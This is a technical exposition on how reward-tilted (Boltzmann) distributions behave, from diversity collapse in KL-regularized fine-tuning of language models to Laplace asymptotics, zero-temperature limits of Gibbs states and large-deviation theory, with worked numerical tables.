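Dymetman argues that this choice arises often in language models. A model that writes one token at a time can easily memorize one correct answer. Reproducing all the correct answers in their base proportions is harder, because the choices at every step have to fit together, and for some answer checkers no such model can reproduce those proportions.

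To show the effect in full, Dymetman trained a policy on the 27 possible sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, so nine are correct. The base model is right about 35% of the time. The policy is a bigram model, so its last token can depend on the middle token but not on the first. Training used exact gradients, with no sampling noise.

| β | Probability of 000 | Next most likely sequences | Entropy (nats) |
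|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37% | spread over many sequences | 2.52 |
| 5 | 63% | 111 (20%), 222 (14%) | 1.10 |
| 10 | 97% | 020 (1.7%), 010 (0.5%) | 0.22 |
| 20 | 99.3% | | 0.06 |
| 100 | 99.6% | | 0.04 |

The ideal limit spreads its probability over all nine correct sequences, with about 49% on the six other than 000, 111 and 222. Its entropy is about 2.0 nats. The trained policy ends up at a total variation distance of 0.67 from this limit, although Dymetman found another bigram policy at a distance of 0.37. The same pattern appeared across eight random base models.

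However, bigram policies that stay closer to the ideal limit are less accurate. The one that minimizes the forward KL is right only about 39% of the time, barely better than the base model. A designer who needs correct answers might reasonably prefer the collapsed policy.

The bigram restriction also explains only part of the collapse. For the policy to be right every time, each middle token must lead to one fixed last token, and the first token must match that last token. This allows at most three sequences, one for each middle token. A policy that always copies the previous token produces exactly 000, 111 and 222, in any proportions. Splitting the probability among them in base proportions is as accurate as always choosing 000 and gives a lower divergence, so it scores higher on the objective. The restriction therefore explains the fall from nine sequences to three, but the fall from three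 to one must come from the training procedure.

Another of Dymetman's tests supports this reading. With the bigram restriction removed, so that the policy can represent π∞ exactly, training from the base model still collapses at large β. The gradient towards correct answers is so steep at the start that the policy puts nearly all its probability on one of them before the penalty has much influence. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β makes the collapse much milder.

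### When the target itself lacks diversity

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that many training objectives would lead to low diversity even if training were perfect. They describe the target in these cases as collapsed, and they identify two ways this happens.

When the penalty is weak, small differences in reward cause large differences in probability. A penalty weight of 0.001, or β = 1,000, has been described as common. At that weight, two answers that are equally likely under the base distribution but differ in reward by 0.1 end up differing in probability by a factor of e^100, or about 10^43. If the rewards come from a model that imitates human judgments, a difference of 0.1 may be mostly noise, yet it effectively eliminates the lower-reward answer.

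If the base strongly favors one of several equally rewarded answers, the target does too. When one correct answer is a thousand times as likely as another under the base, the target keeps that ratio whatever the penalty strength β.

Replacing the penalty with the forward KL, KL(π0‖q), does not solve either problem. Researchers often expect it to preserve diversity, because it becomes infinite if q abandons an option that the base can produce. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimal distribution is then

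q(x) = π0(x) / (β [Λ − r(x)]),

where Λ is a number just above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add to one. Tied options have the same denominator, so they again keep their base ratio. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) shows that this distribution also concentrates on the best option, with a probability of missing of at most (1 − m)/(βΔ). The convergence is much slower than under the usual penalty. In the original three-option example, with rewards of 10, 9 and 5, getting A to 99% takes a β of about 28 instead of 9.2, and getting it to 99.9% takes about 279 instead of 11.5.

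The remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards of all answers above a quality threshold. It picks as an anchor z the good answer that is most likely under the base, and gives every good answer y the new reward

r(z) + (1/β) log [π0(z) / π0(y)].

MARA's bonus for rare answers exactly cancels their low base probability, so all the good answers become equally likely. In the example where A and B tie at 10, A's reward at β = 10 becomes 10.46, and each gets half the probability. As β rises, the bonus δ shrinks toward zero, but βδ stays at log 99, so the split remains even. This is the intermediate case of the two limits. MARA also removes any preference for better answers above the threshold, so the threshold must be chosen carefully.

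Their tests of MARA on language models gave mixed but mostly favorable results:

- They asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to pick 1 or 2 at random, rewarding any correctly formatted answer. With the ordinary objective, all but one of the runs that learned the task ended up giving a single answer. With MARA, many runs stayed close to an even split and were just as accurate.
- On creative questions, a model trained with MARA scored 1.45 or 1.60 on a reward model that the training had not used, depending on the penalty, against 1.32 and 1.28 for two standard algorithms. It also gave more distinct kinds of answer, but a measure based on differences in meaning did not improve and stayed below that of the untrained model.
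- In a search for drug-like molecules, MARA found 6,834 good candidates on average in 10,000 attempts, against 6,569 for an established method. The molecules were about as structurally varied as before.

The number-picking test is weaker evidence for a collapsed target than it appears. Both answers earn the same reward, so the target keeps the base model's ratio between them at any penalty weight. Most of the failed runs settled on 1, the base model's preferred answer, which implies that some settled on 2. A single target cannot explain both outcomes, so the training itself must have concentrated these runs on one answer more than the objective required.

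### Collapse that comes from training

Gradient training need not pass through the tilted distributions on its way to the target, and it can lose diversity along the way. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze training that simply maximizes expected reward, with no penalty. The policy is a softmax over adjustable scores, and training moves the scores in tiny steps along the gradient. If option i has probability p_i and its reward exceeds the current average by a_i, then

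rate of change of log(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j.

For two correct answers with the same reward, the right-hand side is (p_i − p_j) a. While the policy still makes mistakes, the average reward is below 1 and a is positive, so the ratio of the more likely answer's probability to the other's grows. In a tilted distribution, by contrast, this ratio would stay constant. As the wrong answers disappear, a goes to zero and the policy's drift slows.

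Training can make a better answer less likely relative to a worse one. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) constructs a case in which the base model gives the second-best response twice the probability of the best one, and at least 64 other responses earn no reward. As training takes probability away from those zero-reward responses, the ratio of the second-best response's probability to the best one's grows until it is exponentially large. Expected reward rises at every step of this phase, so average reward alone would not reveal the problem. In a tilted distribution, by contrast, raising β always makes the best option more likely relative to worse ones.

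*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that if training with a KL penalty converges, equally good options end up in their initial ratio. Sinha and colleagues describe collapse as inevitable regardless of such a penalty, but their equation covers only the part of the gradient that comes from expected reward. The two results are compatible. The penalty's pull back towards the base ratio is proportional to 1/β, so it is weak when β is large, and training may stop long before the penalty has undone the early drift. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that diversity keeps declining without a penalty, and that adding one preserves some diversity but lowers accuracy on the training problems. Adding a penalty is worthwhile mainly when the base model is already capable.

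Sinha and colleagues isolate the effect using a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. The paths to each destination are duplicated options. If the base spread its probability evenly over the 42 paths, a policy that matched the target would reach the easier destination 83% of the time. They trained a policy with GRPO, a common algorithm that scores each attempt against others in the same group. The policy found both destinations early on but ended up going to the easier one almost 100% of the time.

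Their remedy divides each reward by how often the outcome occurs within the group, so an outcome gains no advantage from already being common. They tested it on three reasoning tasks with many correct answers and measured the share of those answers a trained model could produce. That share rose from 16% to 44% for inferring causal graphs, from 32% to 90% for reconstructing three-dimensional shapes, and from about 10% to 61% for finding logical formulas. The method moves the model toward probabilities proportional to reward rather than toward argmax. With rewards of 10, 9 and 5, the probabilities would settle at about 42%, 38% and 21%. The method also depends on recognizing when two answers are the same outcome, which is easy for a logical formula and much harder for an essay.

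Separating the two kinds of collapse helps explain a puzzling result in language-model training. Dymetman cites several studies in which training on right-or-wrong rewards made a model more accurate on a single attempt, but less likely than the base model to find at least one correct answer in many attempts. The tilted distribution cannot cause this decline, because its chance of being right on every problem is at least as high as the base model's, and so is its chance of succeeding at least once in k independent attempts. The decline must come from the training process, from limits on what the model can represent, or from a failure to generalize to new problems.

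Comparing the probability ratio of two equally rewarded answers before and after training directly tests whether training reduced variety between them. If the ratio is unchanged, any lack of variety was already present in the base model, and only a different base model or different rewards will help. If the ratio has widened, training has moved the model away from the target distribution, and a gentler schedule for β may be enough to correct it.

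## What changes when there are infinitely many options?

With infinitely many options, a sampler can still concentrate on the best ones as the temperature falls, but it does so more slowly. Near a typical peak, the gap between the average reward and the maximum shrinks in proportion to 1/β instead of exponentially, and the divergence from the base distribution grows without limit. In some cases, no limiting distribution exists.

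The finite proof relied on two positive numbers, the base probability m of the maximizers and the gap Δ between the best reward and the next best. Both are zero if the options are the points of an interval, with a uniform base and a reward that peaks smoothly at one point. m is zero because any single point has base probability zero, and Δ is zero because neighboring points have rewards arbitrarily close to the maximum. The old bound on the odds of missing a maximizer is therefore infinite.

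A function can replace these two numbers. Let m(t) be the total base probability of all options with a reward within t of the top. With finitely many options, m(t) equals m for every t below Δ. On the interval, m(t) shrinks to zero as t does, and the convergence rate depends on how quickly m(t) shrinks.

### The Laplace principle

From here on, r* means the essential supremum of the reward, the lowest level that the reward exceeds with base probability zero. For example, the base could be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, with a reward that is at most 1 everywhere except at x = 1/2, where it is 100. The sampler has no chance of drawing exactly 1/2, so this isolated value affects neither Zβ nor the tilted distribution, and r* is at most 1. A spike of any positive width would raise r* to 100. Even if the spike were only 10^−12 wide, a β of 0.28 would already give it more than half of the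 probability.

The Laplace principle states that the soft maximum, (1/β) log Zβ, tends to r* as β goes to infinity. The proof resembles the finite one. Rewards above r* have base probability zero, so Zβ is at most exp(β r*). For any t > 0, options within t of r* have positive base probability m(t), and they alone contribute at least m(t) exp(β [r* − t]). Taking logarithms and dividing by β gives

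r* − t − (1/β) log(1/m(t)) ≤ (1/β) log Zβ ≤ r*.

As β grows with t fixed, the logarithmic term vanishes, so in the limit the soft maximum is at least r* − t. Since t can be arbitrarily small, the limit is r*.

The same comparison shows that options more than 2t below the top have a combined tilted probability of at most exp(−βt)/m(t), which goes to zero as β grows for every fixed t. Bras (2021), in *Convergence rates of Gibbs measures with degenerate minimum*, proves a version for all of d-dimensional space, where the starting measure has infinite total mass and so isn't a probability distribution.

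Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Marinacci, in *A Characterization of Probabilities with Full Support and the Laplace Method*, derive the principle using KL divergence. They assume that the reward is continuous and that the base's support, the smallest closed set that carries all its probability, is compact (in ordinary space, closed and bounded), so r* is the ordinary maximum of the reward on the support. A distribution that always picks the best point has infinite divergence from a continuous base, but one spread over a tiny neighborhood of that point has finite divergence and almost the same reward. As β grows, the penalty for that divergence becomes negligible, so the best achievable score approaches the maximum reward.

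They also prove that, with a single maximizer x*, both the tilted distribution and the average of the sampled points converge to x*. Consensus-based optimization uses such an average to search for the best point, repeatedly moving a swarm of particles towards their reward-weighted average with some random noise. *Quantitative Mean-Field Limits for Recent Variants of Consensus-Based Optimization* (2026) traces the choice of weights to the Laplace principle. If there is more than one maximizer, the average may not converge to any of them. With two equal peaks at −1 and 1, for example, it could tend to 0, where the reward might be very low.

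Convergence is weaker here than in the finite case. The probability of drawing x* exactly is zero at every β, so the total variation distance between πβ and the distribution that always picks x* is always 1. But the probability of landing in any given neighborhood of x* tends to 1 as β → ∞. Probabilists call this weak convergence.

### What a smooth peak costs

Suppose the options are points in d dimensions and the base has a continuous density p0 that is positive at x*. Near a smooth peak, the reward is approximately

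r(x) ≈ r* − ½ (x − x*)ᵀ H (x − x*),

where H is the Hessian of −r at the peak, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the reward curves downwards in each direction. Assume that it curves downwards in every direction. Multiplying by β and exponentiating gives a Gaussian bell curve centered on x*. Its width in a direction with curvature h is 1/√(βh), so quadrupling β halves the width.

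The standard Gaussian integral gives the partition function:

Zβ ≈ exp(β r*) p0(x*) (2π/β)^(d/2) / √(det H).

The expected reward M is the derivative of log Zβ with respect to β, which is r* − d/(2β). Each dimension therefore costs 1/(2β) of reward on average, whatever its curvature, because a sharper direction also gets a narrower spread. Physicists know this as the equipartition of energy. Since the divergence of πβ from the base is βM − log Zβ,

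KL(πβ‖π0) ≈ (d/2) log β + constant.

The constant depends on p0(x*), H and d. In the finite case the divergence levels off at log(1/m), but here it keeps growing.

For example, the base could be uniform on a cube with sides of length 10, centered on the peak, with a reward of minus half the squared distance from the peak. The table gives the average shortfall, r* − M, and the divergence in 1 and 100 dimensions.

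| β | Width in each direction | Shortfall, 1 dimension | KL, 1 dimension (nats) | Shortfall, 100 dimensions | KL, 100 dimensions (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 3.19 | 0.5 | 319 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 5.49 | 0.005 | 549 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.0000005 | 7.79 | 0.00005 | 779 |

Each row locates the peak to one more decimal place, which takes another log 10, or 2.30 nats, per coordinate. There is always another decimal place to find, so the total has no upper limit, whereas in the three-option example it could not exceed 6.91 nats.

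Halving the shortfall near a smooth peak takes another (d/2) log 2 nats, or about 0.35 nats per dimension, however close to the top the sampler already is. With a thousand dimensions, this comes to 347 nats. The soft maximum falls further short of r* because it also subtracts the penalty. Its shortfall is about (d/2)(log β)/β, compared with (1/β) log(1/m) in the finite case.

When the number of dimensions d is large, almost no sample comes much closer to the top reward than the average sample does. A sample's shortfall multiplied by β has mean d/2 and variance d/2. With 1,000 dimensions and β = 100, samples fall short by 5.0 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.22. The probability density is highest at the peak, but the region right around it has so little volume that samples rarely land there.

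De Bortoli and Desolneux (2022), in *On quantitative Laplace-type convergence results for some exponential probability measures*, prove error bounds for such approximations. They use the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. For smooth peaks, the distance between πβ and its limit is at most of order 1/√β, the same order as the width of the bell curve. The reward converges faster than the location, at rate 1/β, because the reward is flat to first order at a peak, so a small error in location lowers it only in proportion to the square of that error.

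### Sharper and flatter peaks

All these rates depend on how m(t) behaves for small t. Ievlev (2026) recalls the general result in *Laplace Asymptotics near Stratified Minimum Sets*. If m(t) behaves like C t^α for small t, then Zβ behaves like exp(β r*) C Γ(α + 1) β^(−α), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. Differentiating log Zβ, as before, gives an average shortfall of α/β and a divergence that grows like α log β.

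For a smooth peak, the options within t of the top fill an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to t^(d/2), so α = d/2. With finitely many options, m(t) equals m once t is small enough, so α = 0 and C = m. The formula then correctly gives no shortfall of order 1/β and no logarithmic growth in divergence.

The next table compares four one-dimensional peaks at β = 1,000,000, each with a locally uniform base. The width is the distance from the peak at which the reward has fallen by 1/β.

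| Reward near the peak | α | Width | Average shortfall (millionths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −\|x\| | 1 | 0.000001 | 1 |
| −x² | 1/2 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| −x⁴ | 1/4 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| −exp(−1/x²) | 0, with a logarithmic correction | 0.27 | about 0.04 |

When the peak is flatter, the sampler earns a higher average reward but locates the maximizer less precisely. This happens because many options are nearly as good as the best, as with near-ties in a finite choice.

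A peak is degenerate when its Hessian is zero in some direction, as in the last two rows. Bras builds on a theorem by Athreya and Hwang, in which the tilted distribution converges to a fixed shape when each direction is magnified at its own rate. If the reward first falls at order 2j in some direction, the distribution's width in that direction is proportional to β^(−1/(2j)). The order can differ between directions at the same peak, for instance quadratic in one and quartic in another. Bras gives an algorithm that finds the directions and their orders for peaks up to order 8. From order 10, terms that mix directions can make the method fail, so the algorithm needs an extra assumption.

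The last reward in the table, Bras's example, has a peak of no finite order because all its derivatives at the top are zero. The peak's width shrinks only as 1/√(log β), so β would have to reach about 10^43 to reduce it from 0.27 to 0.1. Even a continuous reward on a line can produce less regular behavior. Ievlev notes that Zβ may follow no single formula as β grows.

### Which of several equal peaks wins?

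Finitely many tied options keep their base proportions in the limit. For peaks in a continuous space, curvature matters too. The partition function splits into one contribution from each peak. If all the peaks are smooth and equally high, the factors exp(β r*) and (2π/β)^(d/2) are common to all of them and cancel, so that

limiting share of peak i ∝ p0(x_i) / √(det H_i).

Hwang proved the limit theorem behind this formula in *Laplace's Method Revisited* (1980). *A variational framework for modal estimation* (2026) gives the same shares for a uniform base. A broad peak gets more probability because more of the options around it are nearly optimal.

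If two peaks have the same height and base density, but one has curvature 1 in every direction and the other has curvature 100, the first is ten times as wide in each direction at every β. In one dimension the weights are 1 and 1/10, so the broad peak gets 10/11 of the probability. In ten dimensions the sharp peak's weight is 10^−10, so it gets almost none. The last column of the table shows how large β must be for a sharp peak with a reward 0.01 higher to get more probability than the broad one.

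| Dimensions | Broad peak's limiting share in a tie | β at which a sharp peak 0.01 higher draws level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9% | 230 |
| 2 | 99.0% | 461 |
| 10 | all but 1 part in 10^10 | 2,303 |
| 100 | all but 1 part in 10^100 | 23,026 |

This crossover occurs at β = ln(r)/δ, the same rule as for a rare option that beats a common one by δ, except that r is now the ratio of the two peaks' volumes. Since that ratio grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, the required β grows in proportion to it. Below the crossover, a sampler in many dimensions strongly favors broad peaks even when a narrow one is slightly better.

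Changing coordinates does not affect the shares if the base distribution stays the same, because stretching an axis changes the base density and the square root of the Hessian determinant by the same factor. But which distribution counts as uniform depends on the coordinates. Suppose the options are squares with sides from 0 to 1, and the reward has equally sharp peaks at sides of 0.1 and 0.9. If the base is uniform over side lengths, each peak gets half the probability. If it is uniform over areas, larger squares have a higher density per unit of side length, and the shares become 10% and 90%. Cooling does not remove this effect, which is the continuous version of listing an option twice.

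### When the best options form a curve or a surface

The maximizers may also form a continuous set, such as a circle of equally good points. Hwang's theorem covers smooth, compact sets of any dimension. If the reward curves downwards in every direction leading away from these sets, all the probability concentrates on those of the highest dimension as the temperature approaches zero.

The exponent α explains why. A set of maximizers with dimension k in a d-dimensional space has d − k directions in which the reward falls, so its α is (d − k)/2. Its contribution to the partition function shrinks as β^(−α), so the set with the smallest α gets all the probability in the limit. In the plane, an isolated peak has α = 1 and a circle has α = 1/2. If the circle has radius 1, all the curvatures equal 1 and the base is uniform, the odds of the isolated peak against the circle are 1/√(2πβ). The isolated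 peak's share is 3.8% at β = 100 and 0.4% at β = 10,000. In *Asymptotic Analysis of Gaussian Integrals, II*, Ellis and Rosen (1981) derived expansions for maximizers that form a smooth set in a space of functions, a setting from physics.

Along the set of maximizers, the limiting density is again proportional to the base density divided by the square root of a determinant, which now includes only the curvatures in directions leading away from the set (*Superquantile-Gibbs Relaxation for Minima-selection in Bilevel Optimization*, 2025). With a uniform base, if the curvature across a ridge of maximizers is 1 along one half of its length and 100 along the other, the broader half gets ten times as much probability.

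So the finite rule, that the limit is the base restricted to the maximizers, can fail. De Bortoli and Desolneux show this for models that impose constraints on a reference distribution. One method chooses the distribution closest to the reference among those that satisfy the constraints exactly. Another penalizes violations and then lowers the temperature toward zero. The two resulting distributions generally differ by a curvature factor, and the paper shows how to correct for it. In Hwang (1981), *A generalization of Laplace's method*, by contrast, a Gaussian base and a quadratic reward do lead to the base restricted to the maximizers, because the curvature of a quadratic is the same everywhere and so gives no part of the set extra weight.

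The smoothness conditions matter as well. Take a uniform base on the square where x and y both run from −1 to 1, with reward −x²y². The maximizers form a cross, where x or y is zero, but the limit puts all the probability on the point where the arms cross instead of spreading it along them. This happens because the ridge along each arm gets flatter and wider towards the center. At distance s from the center its width is proportional to 1/s, and the integral of 1/s along an arm diverges at the center.

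The probability concentrates at the center extremely slowly as β grows. The inverse temperature β must reach about 14 million before half of the probability has both coordinates within 0.1 of the center, and around 10^399 before 99% does. A simulation at any achievable temperature would show a cross, so an observer would reasonably but wrongly conclude that the limit is also a cross.

Ievlev gives a more practical exception, a robot arm with three joints that has to reach a target in a plane. The combinations of joint angles that reach it exactly form a smooth curve and one isolated point, where a joint is at its limit. The isolated point contributes at the same power of β as the curve, although the "highest dimension wins" rule would give it zero probability. The limiting distribution therefore gives the point positive probability and spreads the rest along the curve.

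### When the sampler never settles

With infinitely many options, the sampling distribution may have no limit because there may be no best option. For example, if the options are the positive integers, with base probability 2^(−n) and reward 1 − 1/n, every integer has a lower reward than the next. As β grows, the soft maximum tends to 1, as the Laplace principle requires, and so does the average reward. But the most likely choice keeps increasing, from 12 at β = 100 to 120 at β = 10,000, and the probability of any particular integer tends to zero. *Under what conditions do Gibbs measures concentrate on the minimizers*, an explanation of Hwang's results, notes that with a continuous reward the tilted distributions can converge only if some option attains the maximum.

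If the reward function is discontinuous, the Boltzmann distribution can converge to an option with low reward as the temperature approaches zero. Suppose the base distribution is uniform on [0, 1] and the reward is x, except that x = 1 has reward 0. As the temperature falls, the samples concentrate near 1, so the distribution converges to one that always chooses x = 1. The expected reward approaches 1, even though the reward at x = 1 is 0.

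Unbounded rewards cause different problems. Take a Gaussian base with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the reward be x itself. The tilted density is proportional to exp(−x²/2 + βx), which, after completing the square, is a Gaussian with mean β and variance 1. Lowering the temperature raises β, which shifts the curve to the right without narrowing it, so the samples never concentrate on a single option. Expected reward is β and the divergence is β²/2, so a budget of K nats allows an expected reward of √(2K).

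If the base distribution has a fatter tail, cooling can become impossible at a positive temperature. With base density exp(−x) on the positive numbers and reward x, the partition function is 1/(1 − β) for β < 1 and infinite for β ≥ 1, so the formula stops defining a distribution at β = 1. The average reward is 10 at β = 0.9 and 100 at β = 0.99.

With a heavy-tailed reward, Zβ is infinite at every positive β. Suppose the base probability of a reward above x is 1/x² for x above 1. This probability falls much more slowly than exp(βx) grows, so the integral for Zβ diverges. There is then no best tradeoff between reward and divergence, because a sampler can get a very large average reward while barely diverging from the base. For example, it can follow the base except for one draw in a million, which it takes from the options with rewards above 10^12. By the convexity of KL divergence, its divergence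 from the base is at most 0.00006 nats, yet its average reward rises from 2 to about 2 million. Rarer draws from further out can raise the average more with even less divergence. A bounded reward prevents this, but not the problem of the drifting integers. Heavy tails are a particular concern when they come from errors in a proxy reward.

A continuous reward on a compact set avoids all of these failures. *Under what conditions do Gibbs measures concentrate on the minimizers* points out that compactness guarantees a sequence of rising β values along which the distributions converge, but different sequences may have different limits. Suppose two peaks tie. Over one range of t, the first has far more base probability within t of the maximum reward. Over the next, smaller range, the second has far more, and they keep alternating as t shrinks to zero. As β grows, smaller values of t matter. If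 each range is wide enough, nearly all the probability moves back and forth between the peaks.

### Infinite strings of symbols

Physicists encountered this question in lattice systems, where each site of an infinite row or grid holds one of finitely many symbols. In one dimension, an option is an infinite string. Its total reward would usually be infinite, so the theory uses a reward per site, called the potential. The tilted distribution then becomes the one that maximizes the average potential plus 1/β times the entropy per site, among all distributions that look the same from every position in the string.

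A potential is locally constant if it depends only on a fixed number of neighboring symbols. *Zero-temperature limit of one-dimensional Gibbs states via renormalization* (Chazottes, Gambaudo and Ugalde, 2009) proves that in one dimension such systems always have a zero-temperature limit. The distance from the limit shrinks exponentially in β once β is large enough. The paper also gives an algorithm that computes the limit in finitely many steps. The algorithm merges each family of equally good strings into a single new symbol, calculates the penalty for switching between these symbols, and repeats the process on the smaller system.

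Even with three symbols, the limit can favour some optimal strings over others. In one of their examples, repeating a symbol carries no penalty, switching between a and b carries a penalty of 1, and switching between c and either of the others carries a penalty of 2. The strings that repeat a, b or c forever are all optimal, but in the limit all-a and all-b get probability one half each and all-c gets zero. At any positive temperature, a typical string consists of long runs with occasional switches. Runs of a and b can alternate with a small penalty, which adds entropy, while including runs of c requires switches with a larger penalty. The share of c is 15% at β = 1, 3.3% at β = 2 and under 0.01% at β = 5.

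The order of limits matters here too. For strings of any fixed length with a uniform base, the rule for finite ties applies, and each constant string gets one third as β goes to infinity. The lattice limit makes the string infinitely long before β goes to infinity. The two results differ once the string is long enough to contain many switches, which requires a length well above e^β (e^β is about 22,000 at β = 10).

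The shares can all be irrational numbers. In an example with four symbols, a, b, c and d, c can switch with each of the others at a low penalty, while d can do so only with c. The limit gives the constant strings of a, b, c and d about 27.3%, 27.3%, 37.4% and 7.9% of the probability, respectively. In both examples, the limit depends on strings that are not optimal, because the penalty for moving between the best strings determines how they share the probability.

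Convergence can fail if the potential depends on symbols at every distance, even when their influence fades exponentially. Chazottes and Hochman (2009) construct such a case with only the symbols 0 and 1 in *On the Zero-Temperature Limit of Gibbs States*. Their potential is minus the distance from a specially chosen set of strings, where a mismatch further along the string counts for exponentially less.

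The special strings consist of blocks of two kinds. A-blocks are more than two thirds zeros and B-blocks are less than one third zeros. The blocks at each stage consist mostly of blocks from the stage before:

- At odd stages, a new A-block repeats a single old A-block many times, while a new B-block can combine old B-blocks in any order. There are then vastly more B-blocks than A-blocks.
- At even stages the roles reverse, and A-blocks become vastly more numerous.

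Let ℓ be the block length at some stage and set β = 2^(3ℓ). A string that does not fit the blocks of this stage is more than 2^(−2ℓ) away from the special set. Multiplying this distance by β gives a penalty above 2^ℓ, far more than any possible gain in entropy, so the sampler uses these blocks almost exclusively. The rules for arranging the blocks over much longer stretches matter only at the scale of 2^(−ℓ·2^ℓ), which is negligible even after multiplication by β. The sampler can therefore combine blocks almost freely, and entropy favors whichever kind is more numerous. As β rises from stage to stage, the typical string never stops switching between mostly ones and mostly zeros.

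Expected reward still converges, so the oscillation does not show up in it. The highest possible potential is zero, and the sampler's average shortfall per site is at most 1/β times the largest possible entropy per site, which gives a bound of (log 2)/β.

Chazottes and Hochman knew of only one earlier example of non-convergence, by van Enter and Ruszel, which used a continuous range of symbols. Chazottes and Hochman also show that in three or more dimensions, oscillation can occur even when the set of symbols is finite and the potential depends only on nearby sites, so a rule with a short description can lack a zero-temperature limit.

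## What does large-deviation theory add?

Large-deviation theory measures how quickly the probability of an unusual outcome shrinks as some parameter grows. For a Boltzmann sampler, that parameter is the inverse temperature β, and each option has its own rate. The probability of an option whose reward is one unit below the best shrinks roughly as exp(−β), and that of an option five units below shrinks roughly as exp(−5β). The theory also explains why a long sequence sampled at a fixed low temperature is almost never the best sequence, and why keeping the best of exponentially many random sequences gives nearly the same result as tilting.

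### The large-deviation principle

The standard example is a run of coin flips. The share of heads in L fair flips tends to one half, and any other share s becomes exponentially unlikely as L grows:

P(share of heads near s) ≈ exp(−L I(s)), where I(s) = s log(2s) + (1 − s) log(2(1 − s)).

The function I is the rate function, and its multiplier L is the speed. The rate is zero at s = 1/2 and rises on both sides, reaching log 2, or about 0.693, when every flip is heads.

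The sign ≈ allows a fairly large error. For 60% heads the rate is 0.0201, so with 1,000 flips the formula gives exp(−20.1), or 1.8 in a billion. The true probability of at least 600 heads is about one-thirteenth of that. Burenev, Cloete and colleagues (2025), in *An introduction to large deviations with applications in physics*, explain that the theory tracks only the exponent. It treats two quantities as equivalent if the logarithm of their ratio, divided by the speed (here, the number of flips), goes to zero.

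The same idea works with β as the speed. A family of distributions μβ satisfies a large-deviation principle with speed β and rate function I if, for every reasonably regular set B of options,

(1/β) log μβ(B) → −(the lowest value of I on B).

Only the lowest value matters, because the most likely way for an event to happen eventually outweighs all the others. The full definition, which Mengue and Oliveira (2024) also use in *Large deviation for Gibbs probabilities at zero temperature and invariant idempotent probabilities*, splits this limit into two inequalities. The upper bound on the probability applies to closed sets, which include their boundaries, and the lower bound applies to open sets, which exclude them. The split is needed because a single point on an interval can have zero probability at every β even though its rate is finite. The two inequalities allow this because a single point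 is closed and contains no nonempty open set.

### Each shortfall has its own price

With finitely many options, the principle follows in one line from the definition of the tilted distribution. Taking logarithms and dividing by β gives

(1/β) log πβ(x) = r(x) + (1/β) log π0(x) − (1/β) log Zβ.

The second term vanishes as β grows and the third tends to −r*, so the rate function is r* − r(x). In the three-option example, where A, B and C have rewards 10, 9 and 5, the rates are 0, 1 and 5. The table shows −(1/β) log πβ(x) approaching them.

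| β | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.54 | 4.32 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 4.93 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 4.99 |
| Limit | 1 | 5 |

The base probabilities slow the approach to the limit but don't change the limit itself. The earlier bound on the odds of missing used the same gap, Δ, for every losing option, whereas the rate function assigns each option its own shortfall. For a set of options, it uses the smallest shortfall in the set.

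The rate is the same for a continuous reward on a compact set, provided the base gives positive probability to every open set. *Contact Large Deviations of Stochastic Vector Bundles* (2026) proves the two bounds needed to show this by applying the argument behind the Laplace principle to one set of options at a time. Dividing these bounds by Zβ, which grows like exp(βr*), gives bounds on the set's probability under the tilted distribution.

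Large-deviation theory describes only exponential rates, so it cannot determine how probability is divided between equally high peaks. Both peaks have rate zero, whatever their widths. The large-deviation principle holds even in the compact example where nearly all the probability moves back and forth between two peaks forever. The distributions never converge, but every option below the maximum still vanishes at its own exponential rate.

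Mengue and Oliveira study options built from infinitely many successive choices, where different sequences of choices can lead to the same result. When the reward of each choice does not depend on the current state, they prove that the exponential rate for a result is the smallest total shortfall along any route to it. Suppose a sampler picks the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1, with a reward of 0 for each digit 0 and −1 for each digit 1. The number 3/4 is 0.11 in binary, so its rate is 2, and the probability of landing very close to it shrinks as exp(−2β). It can also be written as 0.10111…, but that route has infinitely many ones, so its total shortfall is infinite and it does not affect the rate.

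### Varadhan's lemma and its converse

Varadhan's lemma turns a rate function into a formula for exponential averages. If the distributions μβ satisfy a large-deviation principle with rate function I, then for every bounded, continuous function f,

(1/β) log E[exp(β f)] → the highest value of f(x) − I(x).

Each outcome x contributes exp(β f(x)) to the average, weighted by its probability, which is roughly exp(−β I(x)). The outcome with the largest f(x) − I(x) determines the limit.

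The Laplace principle is the special case of Varadhan's lemma in which the starting distribution does not change with β. Such a distribution has rate zero everywhere on its support, so the limit is the maximum of f. The lemma also covers starting distributions that become sharper as β grows. *The large deviation approach to statistical mechanics* (2008) notes that it extends Laplace's approximation from real numbers to more complicated random objects, such as random functions. Some writers also call the general formula the "Laplace principle", which *Random Recurrent Neural Networks Dynamics* traces to Dupuis and Ellis.

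In the three-option example, suppose the sampler follows πβ and option C carries a bonus of f = 6. The rate of C is 5, so f − I is 1 for C and 0 for A, and the average of exp(βf) grows like exp(β). C determines this growth because its probability shrinks only like exp(−5β), while its value of exp(βf) grows like exp(6β). With a bonus of 4, f − I would be −1 for C, and A would determine the limit.

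The function f must be continuous, a condition missing from the simplified statement by Burenev and colleagues. For example, with a uniform base on an interval, let f be 1 at the midpoint and 0 everywhere else. The average of exp(βf) is 1 at every β, so the left side of the formula is 0, while the right side is 1.

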